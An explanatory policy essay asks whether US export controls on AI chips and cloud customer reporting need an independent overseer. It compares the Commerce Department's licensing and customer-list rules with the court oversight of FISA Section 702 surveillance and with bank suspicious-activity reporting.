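# Who Should Oversee US Chip Export Controls and Cloud Customer Reporting?

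## What do the chip and cloud rules require, and who runs them?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, or "the Bureau") at the US Department of Commerce controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, including the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. An under secretary of commerce, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, heads the Bureau. One arm writes rules and decides license applications, and another investigates violations. Most of the Bureau's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out what needs a license, for whom and for what use.

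To decide who may have chips, the Bureau collects information about the companies that sell and buy them and, increasingly, the customers who rent time on them. No court approves this collection, and no independent watchdog is assigned to review it. An overseer would be a body outside the Bureau's chain of command that can approve, inspect, report on or halt what the Bureau does. Whether the Bureau should have one depends a good deal on what information it collects under the rules, and about whom.

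An export license is the Bureau's permission for a particular transaction. Most American exports don't need one. Whether an export does depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. For AI chips, the Bureau's main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates its H200 chip at about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. (The advertised speed is double that because it counts a shortcut for sparse data, which TPP ignores.) The chip rules are strictest for Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. That list has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea.

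### Buying a chip and renting one

A company that ships a chip from California to Shanghai exports it, but one that lets a customer in Shanghai log in to a chip in California or Malaysia sends the customer only the results of a computation. In January 2009 the Bureau issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing power through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, the Bureau did not treat a foreigner's remote use of software on an American server as an export, so long as that person could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

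As a result, except for certain weapons and military uses, a Chinese firm barred from buying a rack of advanced chips could rent time on the same rack in a third country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. The Bureau restricted that access in November 2026 but kept its old opinion. Its new rule applies the license requirement to the chip when someone sends it to a data center or changes its use there, and leaves renting itself outside the definition of an export.

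### How a license application moves

Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, and part 750 of the EAR set the procedure for reviewing export license applications. An American chipmaker that wants to sell 1,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shenzhen, for example, applies through the Bureau's online portal, SNAP-R, and names the parties, the goods and the intended use. Within nine days the Bureau must ask for more information, return the application, decide it, or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, each of which has the right to see any application. The three departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond in that time is treated as having no objection. A department that recommends denial must cite the statute or regulation it relies on.

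If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, a group of working-level officials. For most items, its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, weighs the recommendations and decides within 14 days without a committee vote. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant-secretary-level officials decide by majority vote within 11 days. The losing department has another five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which is made up of the cabinet secretaries and chaired by the Secretary of Commerce. The board votes within 11 days, and a dissenting secretary then has five days to appeal to the President. The order limits the whole process to 90 days, but the wait can be much longer because the clock stops while, for instance, the applicant answers questions or American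 officials check on the foreign buyer.

Only the departments can escalate a case. An applicant facing refusal gets a letter of intent to deny, which gives as much of the reasoning as the government thinks it can safely disclose, and has 20 days to reply. Unless the Bureau changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the letter, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. The under secretary who runs the Bureau, or someone the under secretary picks, decides the appeal. That official may grant an informal hearing, and the decision is final. ECRA exempts most of what the Bureau does from ordinary court review.

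The departments check one another in licensing, so the Bureau does not act alone. Defense may well see a danger in a sale that Commerce favors. But all four departments answer to the same President, and they are deciding whether the chips should be exported. Nobody in the process is assigned to ask whether the government demanded too much information about the buyer's customers.

The Bureau can also restrict a specific company by putting it on the Entity List. Anyone sending the company the goods specified in its entry, often everything the EAR cover, then needs a license, and the Bureau refuses most applications. The End-User Review Committee, chaired by Commerce, decides which companies to list. Its other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. Any member can propose a company, and adding it takes a majority vote. The committee must have reasonable cause to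 believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It doesn't have to warn the company, which may first learn of its listing from the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The company can then request removal in writing, which requires a unanimous vote, but it can't use the internal appeal available to license applicants.

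In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to apply these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In November it suspended the rule for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

### The rules and what they collect

Several chip and cloud measures have come and gone since 2024, and press reports often run them together. They stood as follows in early December 2026:

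| Measure | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer rule | Proposed 29 January 2024 | Never made final |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Published 15 January 2025 | Never enforced; mostly rescinded 19 November 2026 |
| Affiliates rule | Published 30 September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Rule on H200-class chips | 15 January 2026 | In force |
| Guidance on Chinese-headquartered firms | 31 May 2026 | Explains a license requirement that dates from November 2023 |
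| Remote access rule | 19 November 2026 | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House 12 January 2026 | Not law |

The January 2026 rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), loosened the controls. BIS previously presumed that it would deny applications to send chips like the H200 to China or Macau. It now reviews them case by case, provided that the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and that the exporter makes a long list of certifications. Exporters seeking these licenses must now give the government much more information than before. The presumption of denial still applies to Chinese-headquartered firms elsewhere in the world.

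The exporter must report how many units it has shipped to American customers, and show that the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American buyers need. It must also show that the total computing power of the chips sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped within the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment and certify the chips' performance, and the exporter sends the certificate to the Bureau.

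The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security, obtain the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, and send both to the Bureau. KYC procedures are the steps a seller takes to establish who a customer is and what the customer will do with the product. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must supply a list of any intended remote users in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, and of users elsewhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places.

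This list is the part of the rule that matters most for the question of oversight. A laboratory in Wuhan that rents chips from the cloud company in Shenzhen has no dealings with the American exporter, yet the cloud company gives the laboratory's name to the exporter, which passes it to the Bureau. The rule does not provide for notifying the laboratory. The exporter must also verify that, after the sale, the cloud company will not share model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) trained on the chips with anyone not named in the license, unless the Bureau agrees.

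BIS may confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", and it may disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason. It issued the rule without asking for public comment, as ECRA allows.

One office outside the Bureau must approve the forms. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, an agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, before it collects information from the public. The Bureau collected the new certifications under approvals it already held. It expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, about 17 minutes an application, plus a "minimal" amount for the laboratory results. That seems too low for a filing that includes supply data, security descriptions and a list of another company's customers. The budget office is also part of the President's own staff, and a paperwork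 estimate, which measures the burden on the company filling in the form, is a poor measure of how disclosure harms the people named in it.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company or the subsidiary placing the order is located elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, moved that requirement into a different part of the EAR. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, exporters began to wonder whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that it did. Data centers acting in good faith could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". The guidance added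 no reporting duty and affects the flow of information only indirectly, by bringing in license applications that some exporters had thought unnecessary.

### The remote access rule

The rule of 19 November 2026 directly targets rented chips. It followed growing suspicion about where chips end up. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of its evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, since China counts goods by where they were made and the figures include ordinary servers, but the paper argues from the servers' prices that many contain AI chips.

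BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a new section, § 744.24, to the EAR. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data center outside the United States now needs a license if they know the data center will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, because BIS says they do not pose the same national security threat.

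"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, to exceed the threshold. That is a small installation by industry standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek said in its December 2024 technical report that it trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, which have practically the same TPP as the H200. That cluster would have about 2.7 times the threshold TPP.

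Splitting the chips among several linked buildings does not lower the count. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that chips are counted across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole. It is less clear whether different customers' chips are added together. The Bureau's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", whereas the law firm describes the test as covering "companies". Whether five Chinese clients with 200 chips each count as five small customers or one large one could decide who needs a license, and the firm lists aggregation among the issues industry should consider commenting on.

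The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. The EAR treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", which can require its own license. So if a data center in Johor bought its chips to serve local banks and later signs a large Chinese tenant, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must apply for a license, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Morrison Foerster notes that the EAR's usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply here.

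Data centers that served such customers before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". For a foreign operator that depends on the next generation of American chips, losing supply may be worse than a fine. Morrison Foerster adds that the Bureau makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful, which is awkward for an operator that relied on the 2009 opinion and must now describe those arrangements in a license application.

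The government gets its information under § 744.24 mostly from those applications, which must describe the data center and the restricted customers behind the request. Companies keep a larger body of information in their own files. BIS expects data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for direct or indirect ownership by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. An operator has to look into all its customers to find the ones with such owners, so its inquiries also cover many businesses with no Chinese connection. The EAR require companies to keep export records for five years and to produce them when BIS asks.

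A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the government sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if someone reports them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes monthly reports by the exempt companies. But Morrison Foerster places the duty on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, so the seller would be reporting to the government on an American buyer. Unlike license applications, these reports recur and cover transactions that the government has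 already decided to allow.

The rule took effect the day it was published. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on ECRA to impose the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment. The public may comment until 19 January 2027, when two thirds of the grace period for existing services will have passed.

BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the National Security Council (the President's White House forum for security policy) and the Treasury had ordered the rule and written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still issued the rule, and it will receive the applications and handle enforcement. But an overseer whose remit covered only the Commerce Department could question the officials who administer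 § 744.24 and would have no authority over those who drafted it.

### The cloud inside the United States

A chip that never leaves the United States is not exported, so the remote access rule does not cover it. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers there and use them from abroad. The main plans for checking customers of American cloud services are older than the November rule, and none of them is in force.

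Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early and detailed case for such checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They borrowed the idea from banks, which must verify their clients and report suspicious ones. Cloud providers would do the same for customers who rent enough computing power to train the most capable models. Egan and Heim thought this more precise than a ban on selling chips, since a provider can limit a customer's computing power or cut it off at any time. They recommended that the government set a computing threshold and update it as the technology changes, tell providers what records to keep and which high-risk customers to report, hire staff to design and enforce the scheme with industry, and get other countries to take part. The "oversight" in their title refers to the government overseeing AI developers through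 cloud companies. None of the four recommendations would create a body to review what the government does with the reports.

The Bureau followed with its own plan, the cloud customer rule, in January 2024. The rule's legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a President regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Two executive orders called for the rule. In Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, President Trump told Commerce to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, because foreign hackers had been renting American servers to avoid being traced. In Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, President Biden added a duty to report when a foreign person uses an American cloud to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking.

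Under the proposal, providers and their foreign resellers would collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and IP addresses, and would identify the real owners of corporate customers. Providers would keep most of this information themselves and certify to Commerce every year that their checks met the standard. But a provider that knew of a covered training run would have 15 days to report it to Commerce, including the customer's identity and details of the training and the customer's cybersecurity. Commerce could also order providers to refuse or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or whole countries.

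The Biden order set a default test for which runs to report until Commerce wrote its own. It covered runs of more than 10^26 operations in total on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. An H200 performs just under 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster would need about 100,000 of them. The remote access rule applies from 758 H200s. The two thresholds serve different purposes, since one triggers a report and the other a license, but the gap between them suggests that the government now worries about much less computing power than it did, at least when the customer is Chinese.

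President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in force. The proposed identity checks therefore still have the backing of a presidential order, but the reports on training runs do not. Commerce has never issued a final rule, so American cloud companies don't have to do either under the proposal. The identity checks would still intrude on private life more than any other measure here, because they would cover any foreigner who rents a server with a credit card, while the rules in force mostly collect information about companies.

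Congress has been working on a different route, the Remote Access Security Act. It would amend ECRA to let the Bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Bureau could then license access to servers inside the United States without tying its controls to the movement of a chip. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. The sponsors of a Senate version, S. 3519, are Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*. In the same article, Wise (2026) tells companies to expect more customer verification and record-keeping. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill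 among upcoming legislation. The bill would widen what the Bureau may control but would not set up an outside body to oversee how it uses that power.

Another House bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, came closer to outside oversight. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. It would require Commerce to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and let Congress block a sale by joint resolution, as it can with arms exports. This would check chip sales but do little for a cloud customer whose name appears in the file.

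Congress might also pass stricter chip controls as part of the annual defense bill. It was still weighing them on 3 December, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), so it is too early to tell whether they would include any outside review.

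## What outside checks does intelligence surveillance have that these rules lack?

The usual model for an overseer comes from foreign-intelligence surveillance, where the government also collects information about people who are mostly foreign and mostly unaware of it. Overseeing that surveillance involves several jobs, and a body that does one may have no power to do another. For example, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can read an agency's files but can't order it to stop anything.

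The table separates chip licensing from customer reporting, which is the information the government receives about people who buy or rent computing power. Customer reporting includes the lists of remote users in H200 applications and the recurring reports on exempt chip shipments. The cloud customer rule would add to this reporting.

| Job | Foreign-intelligence surveillance | Chip licensing | Customer reporting |
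|---|---|---|---|
| Approve beforehand | A special court, for one target or for a yearly program | The Bureau, with State, Defense and Energy | Nobody approves a particular report; the White House budget office clears the forms |
| Inspect records | Justice Department, intelligence director's office, inspectors general and the court | Commerce's inspector general and GAO, when they choose to audit | The same two, with no standing duty to look |
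| Hear complaints | The court, for companies that receive orders; a separate process for people in some foreign countries | The under secretary who runs the Bureau, for applicants | No channel for the customer |
| Report to the public or Congress | Yearly statistics, reports of violations, edited court opinions | A yearly report to Congress; the law keeps license files from the public | No dedicated report |
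| Order a stop | The court, or Congress by letting the law lapse | The President, or Congress by passing a law; courts in narrow cases | The same as for licensing |

Several of the surveillance overseers, including the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the spy agencies, answer to the President, as the Bureau does. The court doesn't, and it takes part directly in four of the five jobs. Its opinions also supply much of what the public learns.

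### How the surveillance court works

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. The Chief Justice of the United States chooses its 11 members from federal district judges. The court gives two different kinds of approval, and ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) has figures for both.

One check is a court order for a particular target. Suppose the FBI suspects a man in Chicago of working for a foreign spy service and wants to read his email. An official must get the Attorney General's approval and apply to the court under oath. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the application must identify or describe the man and give the facts behind the suspicion. It must also state which communications the FBI wants, for how long, and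 how the FBI will limit what it collects about other Americans. The judge must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds based on those facts, that the man is an agent of a foreign power and that he uses the account or is about to. In 2025 the court issued 278 orders of this general kind, covering an estimated 606 targets.

The other kind of approval covers a whole program. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, let the government make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners outside the United States. Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification describing the type of intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism, along with rules on whom the agencies may target, how they may keep and share what they collect, and when they may search it. The court checks the package against the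 statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. It does not approve individual targets, of which there were an estimated 349,823 in 2025. An analyst who picks a target, such as an arms buyer's email address in Karachi, has to write down the reason, and Justice Department lawyers review the choice afterwards.

The court sometimes refuses government requests. In January 2025 it turned down an FBI application to use a classified technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor. In February it rejected a new program aimed at drug trafficking because two agencies' procedures did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans. The government rewrote the procedures, and the court approved the program in April. The two refusals made the government change its plans, but they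 don't show how carefully the judges read everything else.

After the court gives its approval under Section 702, agencies must report to it every violation they identify, whether it affected an American or a foreigner. The judges can demand an explanation, order a remedy, or limit or end the surveillance. A cloud company that receives a demand for a customer's messages can contest it before the court. If the court then orders the company to comply and it disobeys, the court can hold it in contempt.

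The target isn't told, so the judge hears only from the government. Congress has tried to make up for this by requiring applications to include known facts in the target's favor and by letting the court appoint outside advisers, called amici curiae, to argue for privacy or explain a technology. These advisers take part only when the court brings them in, and they don't represent the target. A chip exporter facing refusal is better off because it can answer the government's reasons.

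The yearly certification is the more useful precedent for the Bureau, because a judge is unlikely to want to examine each name on a Shenzhen cloud company's client list. A court could instead approve rules on what the Bureau collects about those clients, how long it keeps their names and which other agencies may search them.

### The unpublished ruling of March 2026

How well this system works depends heavily on the agencies themselves, as a dispute over search tools has shown. Under Section 702, agencies could target only foreigners, but those foreigners' messages include many to and from Americans, and agencies search for these without a warrant. In April 2024 Congress required FBI staff to record a reason and get approval before each search about an American, and required the Justice Department to audit the searches.

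That August, Justice Department reviewers learned that the FBI had a filtering tool that got around the requirements. Searches made with it were not counted or audited, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by a legal advocacy group that favors warrants. The FBI's official figure for 2024, 5,518 search terms, therefore omits an unknown number. The FBI has since turned off the tool, but Congress and the public had been relying on incomplete statistics.

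On 17 March 2026 the court renewed Section 702 surveillance for a year but objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies. The White House had until 16 April to appeal or fix the problems, according to government talking points described in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The New York Times reported that the judge had treated narrowing results to one American's messages as a search about that American, which triggers the stricter limits. The opinion is secret, so the public has had to rely on press accounts.

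Congress had received the opinion by the end of April. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish it within 15 days, but the administration did not. Senator Ron Wyden's office reproduced their letter in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. On 3 June Wyden (2026), a Democrat and long-time critic of the program, told other senators that the opinion described "serious abuses" and referred them to a classified letter that they could read only at the Senate's security office.

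The 2024 law also gives the government 180 days to finish reviewing important FISC opinions for declassification. Starks (2026), in *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*, reported that this deadline passed on 13 September, although Attorney General Todd Blanche had promised to meet it. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of flouting the law. On 24 November, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued ODNI for the opinion, which was still secret in early December.

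Members of Congress have also had trouble getting access to the court. The 2024 law entitles certain members to attend the court's proceedings. Grassley and Durbin (2025), the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, complained to the Attorney General about the rules the Justice Department wrote for those visits.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Surveillance continued because the law keeps existing court orders valid until they expire, in this case on 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need an individual order for each target unless Congress acts.

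Supporters want to renew the program before the new Congress takes office. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reports that one Republican senator plans to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that, as of 18 November, it was undecided whether the bill would include it. Meanwhile, the program operates under a ruling that the public can't read.

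In June, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to authorize surveillance that the law's lapse would interrupt. The surveillance would then rest on the President's authority, which could leave the court with no role.

The court was still useful in this dispute. Government reviewers found the first tool, a judge objected to later ones, and members of Congress read the objection and used it in the fight over renewal. The failure was in informing the public, because the executive branch controls what it declassifies. An overseer of the Bureau would have the same weakness if it needed Commerce's permission to publish. It would also need its own access to the files, since an agency that doesn't count its searches can't report them. A similar misuse of customer lists at the Bureau would not come before a judge.

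### How far the comparison holds

There are good reasons not to treat an export license like a wiretap. A chipmaker applies because it wants to make a sale. It knows the government regulates that sale, hands over the information by choice, and can abandon the deal if officials ask too much. Officials learn who owns the buyer and how many chips it wants, but they seldom see anyone's messages. If they judge wrongly, the applicant usually loses a sale. It knows about the decision and can appeal, though only to the Bureau.

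Congress required a court's approval for surveillance under Section 702 even though every target was foreign, so the objection that most of the companies under scrutiny are foreign is a weaker one. Much of the court's concern is with Americans whose messages the agencies collect while monitoring foreigners, but the Bureau's rules can reach Americans too. The recurring reports on exempt chips concern buyers with American headquarters or parent companies, although a company's purchase of servers is much less private than a person's email.

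Most of these objections concern the applicant, so they don't apply to the laboratory in Wuhan on the cloud company's client list. Much like someone under surveillance, the laboratory has asked the US government for nothing, and if it doesn't know that it is in the file, it can't correct a mistake about its ownership.

The information can be sensitive even when it contains no messages. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) explains that under the cloud customer rule, reports on large training runs would include the expected computing power, the start and completion dates, details of the model, and the customer's history of security breaches. A rival could use the dates and computing power to estimate when a new model would be ready and roughly how large it would be. The paper also cites a group of French AI experts who warned President Macron that the American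 plans threatened privacy and trade secrets.

Agencies can also share the reports they receive. Other departments see the license files, and ECRA directs agencies that enforce export controls to exchange licensing and enforcement information where enforcement requires it. Some sharing is essential because an investigator tracing smuggled chips needs to know who said they would receive them. Surveillance agencies also share what they collect, but under Section 702 a court has approved the limits on that sharing.

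Existing safeguards for foreigners would not provide the outside checks these rules lack. A 2022 executive order lets people in qualifying countries complain if they think American intelligence agencies have mishandled their data. The process covers signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and similar material, so it would not normally cover a cloud company's report to Commerce. China is also not a qualifying country. Allison and Triolo expected European privacy campaigners to use the cloud rule as a new ground for challenging data transfers to the United States.

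The case for an overseer is therefore much stronger for customer reporting than for licensing. Licensing already involves four departments that argue with one another and an applicant with a reason to object. Requiring a court to approve every chip sale would mostly repeat their work and delay exports, although checking past decisions for favoritism or error could be useful. In customer reporting, the government and the company filing the report may both be satisfied, while the person it describes has no say. A single H200 application can involve both licensing and customer reporting.

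The kind of oversight needed also depends on how many companies and people the rules cover. Allison and Triolo thought that the training reports would at first affect only a handful of foreign companies rich enough to build the most advanced models. A standing court would be hard to justify for a few dozen filings a year. The identity checks in the same proposal would cover far more people, but providers would hold most of the records, so an inspector would have to review what the government requests from them as well as what it holds.

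### Reports from banks

Banking, the model for the cloud proposals, is a closer comparison than wiretapping. American banks must report suspicious transactions, generally of $5,000 or more, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. They normally have 30 days to file after spotting the problem, and they may not tell the customer. Financial companies filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. They also filed about 20.8 million reports on cash transactions above $10,000, which are required even when nothing seems suspicious.

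No court approves these reports before banks file them, and investigators at agencies with access can search the database without a warrant. Bank regulators check that banks report what they should. Banks therefore have good reason to file when in doubt, because they risk a penalty for missing a suspicious payment and little for reporting an innocent one. Cloud providers would probably respond the same way to a duty to report training runs. The Treasury's inspector general and GAO can examine what the government does with the information, and Congress can ask for more.

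Much of their work has examined whether the reports are useful. In 2020, GAO estimated from a survey that 72 percent of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Compliance took up about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks it studied and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. In 2024, GAO found that law enforcement had opened only about 5 percent of the cash reports filed over the previous decade. A fixed threshold evidently produces many reports that nobody reads, which is a reason for caution about the recurring reports on exempt chip shipments.

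A law Congress passed at the start of 2021 requires the Justice Department to report each year on how agencies use the bank reports, and GAO called in 2022 for better statistics from the department. This review is weaker than a surveillance court's, but the Bureau has no equivalent duty to report how it uses customer lists. Supporters of lighter oversight can fairly point out that the United States has collected financial reports for more than 50 years without asking a judge to approve them.

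But the audits did not prevent a serious breach. Starting in 2017, Natalie Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, gave a BuzzFeed News reporter thousands of confidential suspicious activity reports. In 2020 BuzzFeed and its partners used more than 2,100 of them to show that large banks had kept moving money they suspected was illicit. The stories served the public, but the files named people who had not been charged with a crime. Edwards pleaded guilty and was sentenced to six months in prison. Requiring a judge to approve each report would not have stopped the leak, because Edwards already had access to the database. Closer checks on who was opening the files, and why, might have caught it sooner.

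## Has the lack of an independent overseer caused harm?

The Bureau has had no publicly known incident like the Edwards leak. Most complaints about the Bureau concern slow licensing, chip sales linked to payments, and weak enforcement. An overseer might prevent four kinds of harm: collecting or sharing too much customer data, treating a company wrongly or without reasons, granting or refusing licenses for improper reasons, and failing to enforce the rules.

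An overseer would make a difference only if it learned of a problem in time, understood it, and had some power to change the outcome. Even such an overseer might not have changed some of the most criticized decisions, because they were policy choices that the President or a cabinet secretary was entitled to make.

### Customer data

There appears to be no public evidence that officials have misused the customer information they receive under the chip rules, or that anyone has leaked it. But these rules are new. Exporters have had to list a Chinese buyer's remote users only since January 2026, and the remote access rule was about two weeks old in early December.

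Hackers have broken into Commerce's systems, though. In 2006, intruders working through Chinese servers attacked the Bureau's computers. The Bureau cut off its staff's internet access and replaced hundreds of machines, but said it had no evidence of lost data. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email. Neither attack is known to have exposed license files. An overseer with technical staff might have found weaknesses in the Bureau's network before the 2006 attack, but inspecting Commerce would not have revealed the problems at Microsoft.

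Critics warned of such thefts when Commerce asked for comments on the cloud customer rule. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, argued in its submission, *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), that providers would hold names, card numbers and IP addresses that hackers would want to steal. It also argued that the checks would reach Americans, since a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. It expected many Americans to stop using domestic services as a result.

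The point about Americans is good, but the burden would depend on how much a provider had to ask. Requiring every customer to state an address is much less intrusive than requiring a passport. But a provider that accepted every customer's word would not catch many of the foreign hackers Commerce wanted to identify.

The group also objected to an exemption for providers that voluntarily cooperate with law enforcement, including by giving investigators access to forensic data. It feared that companies seeking to qualify would hand over more than the law requires. An overseer could be most useful here, because a provider that shares data voluntarily has no order to contest and its customers may never find out. An inspector would need to see Commerce's agreements with the providers and a log of what the providers shared.

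The rule has caused none of these feared harms because Commerce never finalized it, so their absence is not evidence that the rule would have been safe.

Secrecy also makes the lack of known abuses under the existing rules weak evidence that none have occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that someone has seriously misused the files, and that one in ten such cases would become public. Hearing of no case should then lower the estimate only to about 18 percent. If nine in ten would become public, the estimate should fall to about 2 percent.

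The chip files are probably closer to the first example. They are confidential by law, the laboratory in Wuhan doesn't know it is named in them, and the exporter that named it has little reason to complain. The public is much more likely to hear about delayed licenses, because the applicants know they are waiting. The public record may therefore understate misuse of customer data in particular, though it gives no reason to assume any has occurred.

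### Companies treated wrongly or without reasons

The Bureau can seriously harm a company before hearing its side. In October 2025 it put Chinese and Hong Kong subsidiaries of Arrow Electronics, a large American distributor, on the Entity List over parts found in drones used by Iranian-backed groups. Later that month Arrow announced that the Bureau would remove them. The quick reversal suggests either that the evidence was weaker than officials had thought or that Arrow offered new safeguards. An overseer that read the file before publication could have asked whether anyone had spoken to the parent company. But it would have had to work fast, because a delay gives a company that is diverting parts time to buy more.

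Other listings last for years. The Bureau listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips, in October 2018, saying its production threatened the long-term viability of American suppliers to the military. Days later the Justice Department announced charges that Jinhua had conspired to steal trade secrets from the American company Micron. A federal judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024, but the company stayed on the list.

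The two decisions are consistent, since a listing requires much less proof than a conviction. But part of the case against Jinhua had failed in court, which was a good reason to reconsider the listing. A reviewer with access to the committee's file could have asked for a new written justification. If officials still thought the factory threatened American suppliers, a reviewer without power over policy would have to accept that policy judgment.

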